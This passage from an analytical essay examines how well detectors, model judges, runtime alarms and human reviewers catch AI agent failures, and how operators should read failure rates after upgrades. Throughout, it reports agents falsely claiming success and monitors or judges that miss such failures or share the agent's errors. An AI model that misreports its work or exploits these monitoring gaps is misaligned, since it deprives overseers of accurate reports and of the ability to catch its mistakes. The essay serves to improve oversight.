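Advani's most striking comparison is less reliable. If a reviewer checks the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have found only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64 is the fairer comparison. Unlike the judges, the classifier learned from labelled examples.

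Results from Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, call for similar caution. In AppWorld, coding agents work with personal apps and record whether they succeeded. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but every run compared was a failure, and the test was to separate runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. The judges were asked whether the agent had finished its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time would have scored about 0.5. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either method catches failures among successes.

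### When high recall isn't detection

A detector can reach high recall by flagging almost everything. Mohammadi (2026) measured this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. A script completes each case correctly, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of the run. Comparing a detector's verdicts on the two versions shows whether it detected the fault.

A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Mohammadi calls the two kinds "loud" and "silent", but one of the "silent" faults, issuing a correct refund without the required eligibility check, is closer to a corrupt success. The judge also flagged 33% of the correct runs. Subtracting its flags on the matching correct runs lowers its detection rates to 39% for loud faults and 5% for silent ones. A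 smaller judge flagged 99% of faults and all 100 correct runs.

The 14-billion model did far better when it was given every step and instructions to check each one, catching every fault that left the final reply unchanged and flagging none of the 100 correct runs. It still caught only 18% of the invented promises added to otherwise correct replies. Changing the judge's input and instructions improved its recall on most silent faults without changing the model, which weakens the third premise. However, an injected fault is probably easier to detect than a real one, because it is the only thing wrong with the run.

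### Alarms that watch how the agent works

Kumar and colleagues built CURA to raise an alarm while a computer-use agent is still running. It doesn't judge the result. At each step it combines signals such as the amount of text the agent produces, phrases like "not working", unusual step times and whether the screen is one the agent has seen before. If S_t measures how far step t departs from successful runs, the accumulated risk is

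W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).

The total falls during normal steps and builds up over a series of unusual ones. CURA raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that false alarms should stay below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence.

With a limit of 10%, CURA's alarm caught 42% of the stronger agent's 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It missed about 41 failures, or 11% of all tasks. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks. Most of the failures it missed ended quickly, with the agent confidently and incorrectly claiming success.

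Failed runs tend to be longer, and much of this performance comes from that difference in length. At similar false-alarm rates, an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% on separate test runs.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) argue that any detector should have to beat such simple measures. They scored several detectors on 660 τ-bench runs, only 64 of which had succeeded:

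| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| Language model as judge | 0.43 |
| Distance of the agent's internal activity from successful runs | 0.79 |

The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Because 90% of the runs did fail, its precision would look excellent, but its scores separated good runs from bad no better than chance.

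The internal-activity detector performed best, but many of the failures it was tested on ended with the agent handing the task to a human, which is easy to notice. When Naagarajan and Streif excluded runs with tool errors, the detector's AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.72. An airline that rents its model from another company usually couldn't use this detector, because it would have no access to the model's internal activity.

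Rules on tool calls are easier to apply, but their recall can be hard to measure. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a model that gave correct values from a component's datasheet without opening it. They wrote rules that flag runs with missing tool calls. The rules flagged none of 207 good runs and all 50 runs from which the researchers had removed those calls. The result on the 50 runs was certain in advance, because the rules check for the calls that were removed. No one has yet measured how many wrong answers the rules would miss when the agent does open the datasheet.

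### Whether detectors keep up

The break-even calculation assumed that an upgrade leaves recall for each failure mode unchanged. There are several reasons to doubt that.

Stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to answer questions and to check answers. For a given checker, the share of wrong answers it caught fell substantially as the answering model became stronger. Better checkers helped most on questions of medium difficulty. There was little left to gain on the easiest questions, and even strong checkers sometimes helped little on the hardest. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents with tools. Still, it suggests that an airline that upgrades its agent but keeps the old judge should expect the judge to catch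 a smaller share of failures.

Advani's classifiers transferred quite well to unseen models. When Advani left one model out of the training data and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.91 and the worst was 0.85. The average could exceed the 0.83 for new tasks because the tasks in this test were familiar. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models, although the benchmark had also changed. Moving between airline and retail tasks reduced the score to about 0.67–0.70, but adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain restored the simplest classifier to 0.83.

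CURA transferred less well. When a stronger model took over the planning, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.72 and false alarms tripled. The stronger planner worked only on second attempts, so these tasks were probably harder than average, which may account for part of the drop. Repeated actions and screens were among the best predictors of failure for the weaker agent in the study but not for the stronger one, so a team whose alarm relied on them would have to rebuild it after upgrading. The amount of text predicted failure for both agents.

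Upgrading an agent may also reduce false alarms from model judges. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that judges flagged a weaker agent's successful runs more readily because those runs looked more like failures, though the comparison used only ten successful runs of the weaker agent.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

Agents can also write their own detectors, and stronger agents might write better ones. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested this in *Blind to What They Can Fix* with agents that write programs for jobs such as playing a game or compiling a daily report. The agent improves its program over several rounds and adds checks that should raise an alarm when something goes wrong. The program then runs alone, and the researchers change its environment. They count a failure when the program's performance drops by more than half.

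With Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four of five domains and caught all eight in the fifth. In a game where a submarine rescues divers, one check tested whether reaching a diver increased the number on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one and rescues fell to zero, but the check raised no alarm because it never ran. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7% of the failures in that game.

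In a domain where the program manages the capacity of an online service, the checks missed 95% of failures in the first generation of programs, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. The same model wrote every generation, so these figures don't show the effect of a model upgrade. The decline counts against the argument that undetected failure rises, but the miss rate was still high in the third generation.

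The instructions mattered more. When the researchers told the agents that only a broken check would call them back to repair the program, the share of failures that Codex's detectors missed fell from 69% to 6% in the diver game and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100%. This is the best evidence in the study that a stronger model can produce better detectors, though only when it is told what they are for. Asking for the widest possible coverage didn't work, because the resulting monitors in the diver game missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes.

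### When the agent and the judge make the same mistakes

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, and this may become more common as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. A standard measure of similarity removes this effect:

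k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With observed agreement of 91%, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. In a separate test, all nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

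*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But when a model graded others against its own answers, it overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers it marked wrong wherever its own were mistaken. An airline whose agent becomes stronger than its judge might therefore get more false alarms.

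More recent judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For five small open models, the figures were 66% and 0.20. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is roughly

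n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. The three frontier judges are therefore worth about 1.4.

However, the stronger judges make far fewer errors, and correlation describes only how those errors overlap. Based on these averages, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, and two small judges on about 16%. Shared errors, like silent failures, can become rarer while making up a larger share of all errors. The frontier judges' majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the small judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges' vote was right 68% of the time and the small judges' vote 69%.

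The evidence on agent tasks is thinner. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three frontier judges overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The paper attributes this low overlap to the judges' different levels of strictness. The overlap could still be higher than chance. If two judges each made independent errors on 10% of items, only about 5% of the items that either got wrong would be shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated when it switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

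Some judges are already good. The best one in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reached 90.9% accuracy and closely tracked human estimates of 24 agents' success rates. Where a program can read the final state, it may do better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programmed checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that judges add most when they read evidence the agent didn't use. For the airline, that would mean giving the judge the database as well as the conversation. The paper also recommends measuring how often a judge accepts the errors the agent actually makes, which is more useful to an operator than the correlation between two judges.

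### Whether silent failures fall

The third premise holds for some detectors, but a team can often improve a detector's recall by giving it better evidence or clearer instructions. Whether the unstated premise holds depends on which models the team compares. With the agent's own report as the only detector, missed failures became rarer between the two computer-use agents in *CURA*, but more common from Claude Sonnet 5 to Claude Opus 5 on the robot tasks.

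The *WORLDBENCH* results can be read in the same way, with the task's own tests as the detector. A run fails if it doesn't pass those tests or if it damages an unrelated file, and the tests miss the runs that pass but do damage:

| Model | Failures, of all runs | Recall of the tests | Missed failures, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 85% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.9% | 78% | 16.8% |
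| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.8% | 80% | 10.1% |

Detectors catch a smaller share of failures with either of the stronger models than with Llama-3.1-8B, but with Gemini-3.1-Pro the total failure rate drops enough that they miss fewer failures overall.

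## How to read a fall in the failure rate

After an upgrade, the airline sees only how many runs its detector flagged. This count leaves out the failures the detector missed and includes false alarms. In the preceding example, the detector flags 33.5% of the old model's runs, made up of 30.5% that failed and 3% that succeeded (5% of all successful runs). After the upgrade in which silent failures rise, it flags 11.8%. The flag rate has fallen by almost two thirds, but the true failure rate has only halved, from 40% to 20%.

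### From flags to failures

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out the necessary adjustment. For agents, it is

F = (p − a) / (R − a),

where F is the true failure rate, p is the fraction of runs flagged, R is recall and a is the false-alarm rate, the fraction of successful runs that the detector flags. It follows from p = F × R + (1 − F) × a, which just adds up the correct and incorrect flags. The detector has to flag failed runs more often than successful ones, or the formula is useless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to model judges and estimates their error rates from labelled examples.

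For the old model, the formula gives (33.5 − 5) / (76.25 − 5), which is the correct 40%. If the airline uses the old recall again after the upgrade, it gets (11.75 − 5) / (76.25 − 5), or 9.5%. The truth is 20%, and the formula finds it only with the new recall of 38.75%. The table adds the other upgrade from that example, in which silent failures fall:

| | Old model | New model, silent failures up | New model, silent failures down |
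|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all runs | 33.5% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Failure rate, using the old recall | 40% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Failure rate, using the correct recall | 40% | 20% | 13% |

The share of runs flagged differs by only about one percentage point between the two upgrades, but one leaves the airline with nearly twice as many missed failures as the other.

Reusing old error rates can reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. A second judge produced the same reversal. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from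 Qwen, and they caught especially few of Gemma's mistakes.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model avoided the false confidence, but the 95% interval for the first judge then ran from −64 to +53 points. A better method makes an estimate from a sample of answers with known correct labels, then uses the judge's verdicts on the rest only to refine it, giving them little weight if the judge is poor. This method put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 13 to 15 points. These were exam questions, not agent runs, but an airline that changes its model has the same reason to label a fresh sample.

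Lower recall also magnifies errors in the flagged rate. In the airline example, R − a falls from 0.71 to 0.34, so a one-point error in the flagged rate shifts the estimated failure rate by 1.4 points for the old model and by 3 points for the new one. The false-alarm rate needs enough labels too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, estimated one false-alarm rate from only three labels. Three of the four failure rates corrected with it came out below zero.

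The correction fails when a detector flags nothing, because p is then zero and the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* tested an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The system's automatic gate flagged none of 100 generated conversations, while human review found 23 distinct defects in them.

The model judge in that system noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule, so the notes had no effect. Before the airline corrects its flagged rate, it should find out which signals the rate includes.

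### Precision when failures are rare

Precision depends on the failure rate as well as on the detector:

precision = F × R / (F × R + (1 − F) × a).

The fall from 91% to 66% in the first upgrade had two causes. Failures became rarer, which would have lowered the figure by 12 points even if recall had stayed at 76%. The drop in recall accounts for the other 13 points.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the effect with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick ones. Axelsson applies this reasoning to software that detects attacks on computer systems. Attacks are rare among the events the software monitors, so the limiting factor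 in its usefulness is its false-alarm rate.

As an agent fails less often, a larger share of the flags raised with the same detector are false alarms. If a detector catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs, 13% of its flags are correct when the agent fails in 1% of runs, and 1.5% are correct when it fails in 0.1%. For half of the flags to be correct at a 1% failure rate, a detector that still catches 76% of failures would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.8% of successful runs.

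When most of a detector's alarms turn out to be false, the cause may be a better agent rather than a broken detector. The detector can still become impractical to use, since someone has to read every flagged run.

### Reviewers who rarely find anything

People also get worse at finding failures when failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

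If the airline's reviewers behaved like this, they would miss about 35 failures in 1,000 runs when half of the runs failed, and about three when 1% failed. They would miss far fewer failures in total, but the share they missed would rise from about 7% to 30%. Reviewers who find seven failures in 1,000 runs have therefore probably missed another three. Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

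Reviewers miss agent failures even when they aren't rare. In *Catching One in Five*, two people separately labelled the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

The airline can measure its reviewers' recall by slipping known failures into their queue, which also makes failures less rare there. It could create these failures with Mohammadi's method of inserting a fault into a good run, though real failures of the new model would be better once the airline has found some.

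### Checking the runs that nobody flagged

The most direct way to find missed failures is to check a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose the airline checks 200 from the new model and finds that 28, or 14%, failed. Unflagged runs make up 88% of all runs, so missed failures are about 12% of all runs. Staff have confirmed flagged failures in another 7.8%, which brings the total failure rate to about 20%.

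The 95% interval for that total is about 16% to 25%, which is wide but excludes the 9.5% that the airline got by reusing the old recall. The audit also produces its own estimate of recall (7.8 / 20.1, or 39%), so it doesn't need a separate one.

The auditor has to compare the database with the policy, because the transcript of a forbidden cancellation can look normal. The airline could check a larger share of the runs most likely to contain an undetected failure, such as those with more than fifty steps. In *CURA*, claims of success in runs that long were often false. The airline would then have to weight the results so that these runs count only in proportion to their share of all runs.

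An audit that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is F, the chance of seeing no failures in n random runs is (1 − F)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit with 95% confidence, a method called the rule of three. If an audit finds no failures in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 unflagged conversations a month would miss 100 failures a month. If the auditor notices only 70% of failures, the upper limit rises to 1.4%.

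The rule also applies to recall. In the coffee study, the gate caught none of the 23 defects that people found, so its recall could still be as high as 13%. That limit assumes the 23 are a fair sample of all the defects, but human reviewers may have found the easier ones.

Another method compares two detectors. Biologists use it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. If one detector finds n₁ failures, a second finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

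n₁ × n₂ / m.

The formula works only if someone first removes the false alarms. For the two people in the coffee study, it gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, compared with the 16 that at least one of them marked. One of the 16 may not have been a real defect, but that hardly changes the result. This suggests that together they missed very little. But both read only the transcripts, so both would have missed an order that went wrong without leaving a trace there, and the estimate wouldn't include it.

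When two detectors have the same blind spots, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. This happens even if neither detector influences the other. Say the airline adds a second detector with the same recalls as the first, 95% for loud failures and 20% for silent ones, and that within each group the two make independent errors. These are the expected results for 1,000 runs of each model, using the upgrade in which silent failures rise:

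| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 400 | 200 |
| Found by each detector | 305 | 78 |
| Found by both | 275 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 339 | 117 |

Both detectors find the loud failures easily and mostly miss the silent ones, so the overlap between them mainly reflects how easy the loud ones are to find. The estimate is 15% too low for the old model and 41% too low for the new one. An airline that relied on it would think failures had fallen by 65%, when they had fallen by half.

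Estimating each group separately solves this in principle. For the new model's silent failures, each detector finds 30 and both find six, so the formula gives the correct total of 150. With an overlap this small, though, chance can change the estimate a lot. Four shared failures would give 225, and nine would give 100. Two model judges would probably be a poor pair, because the errors of frontier judges were strongly correlated in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A database check and a model judge are more likely to miss different failures.

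### Fewer failures per run, more harm in total

Even an accurate failure rate describes the average run and not the damage that an agent does. The expected harm from missed failures is

H = N × Σ f_i (1 − r_i) c_i,

where N is the number of runs, c_i is the average cost of one failure in mode i, and f_i and r_i are that mode's rate and recall, as before. An upgrade can reduce every failure rate and still increase H, because a better agent usually gets more work and more authority.

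Take the better of the two upgrades, in which silent failures fall. The airline is pleased with it, doubles the number of conversations that the agent handles, and lets it make larger refunds. With made-up costs, the weekly figures might look like this:

| Per week | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 335 | 214 |
| Failed | 400 | 260 |
| Failed and missed | 95 | 133 |
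| Average loss per missed failure | $60 | $150 |
| Loss from missed failures | $5,700 | $19,950 |

Flags and failures have both fallen, in absolute number as well as in percentage. But the loss from missed failures has more than tripled, because there are about 1.4 times as many of them and each causes 2.5 times as much loss.

The airline may still have been right to upgrade. Its staff used to handle the extra 1,000 conversations and made mistakes too, so a fair comparison includes their errors and wages. The agent also resolved 1,740 conversations correctly, up from 600. But the losses suggest that the airline should spend more on review, even though the fall in flags suggests it could spend less.

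The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls if agents are given enough additional tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The failure rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks therefore fell from 77% to 54%. If researchers delegated over 43% more of those tasks in October than in March, the number of failures still rose.

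The number of tasks given to agents probably grew. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, though some of that growth could come from longer tasks rather than more of them. At peak times, two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, which leaves less attention for each one. Some researchers also said that agents produced low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

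### Longer tasks

As models improve, people also give them longer tasks, and a longer task has more places to fail. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, a task of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time. A model that makes a quarter as many mistakes per step would still fail on 22% of tasks with 100 steps. (This treats the steps as independent and ignores recovery.)

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. Its 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which it predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't mean that the agent works for that long, since agents are usually several times faster than people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

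| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

By definition, each of these models fails on about half of the tasks at its own horizon. If users always chose tasks of that length, the failure rate would have stayed at about 50% from the first model to the last, even though the models improved enormously. The work lost in one failure would have grown from 30 seconds of a person's time to 12 hours. A failure rate can therefore stay flat while models improve and each failure loses more work.

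The figures for recent models are rough. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. An operator whose agent moves up to half-hour tasks without trouble shouldn't expect the move to 5-hour tasks to go as smoothly.

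METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on work that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

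In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that the tasks agents can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest, and are lengthening more slowly. The comparison is worth taking seriously, but data from real use are skewed too, because people choose which tasks to delegate. Detectors also have the least evidence to work with on open-ended tasks, so a fall in failures on checkable tasks is weak evidence about how many failures go undetected on open-ended ones.

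### When the tasks change

The overall failure rate can fall even if the new model is worse at every kind of task. Suppose the airline's old agent handled equal numbers of baggage questions and cancellations. At the time of the upgrade, the airline adds the agent to its app, where people mostly ask about baggage, and sends most cancellations to staff:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage questions, failed | 50 of 500 (10%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
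| Cancellations, failed | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All conversations, failed | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 168 of 1,000 (17%) |

The total failure rate has almost halved because the agent now gets easier work. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Applying the new model's rates to the old mix of tasks gives a failure rate of 36%, which shows that the upgrade was a mistake. Conversely, an airline that gives a better agent harder cases may see its failure rate rise and blame the model.

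OpenAI avoids part of this problem by reporting success rates separately for shorter and longer tasks. A change in the mix of the two groups couldn't reverse the result. Even if every task in March had been in the shorter group and every task in October in the longer one, success would still have risen from 23% to 35%.

A shift in the kind of work could matter more. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The same model would succeed on 52% of tasks overall if the two kinds were equally common, and on 68% if there were four monitoring tasks for every coding task. As Infobae notes, OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. But OpenAI's September report also describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks.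 If that happened within each length group, the published figures understate how much the models improved.

Reweighting works only if the categories capture what makes a task hard. If the new model's cancellations are mostly group bookings and the old model's were mostly single tickets, the 60% and the 50% aren't comparable either. A safer approach is to keep a random sample of the old model's conversations and, before changing what the agent is allowed to do, run the new model on the same requests with a simulated customer and a copy of the database. Tasks the old agent never did have no earlier agent failure rate, so the airline would have to compare the new agent with the staff who used to do them.
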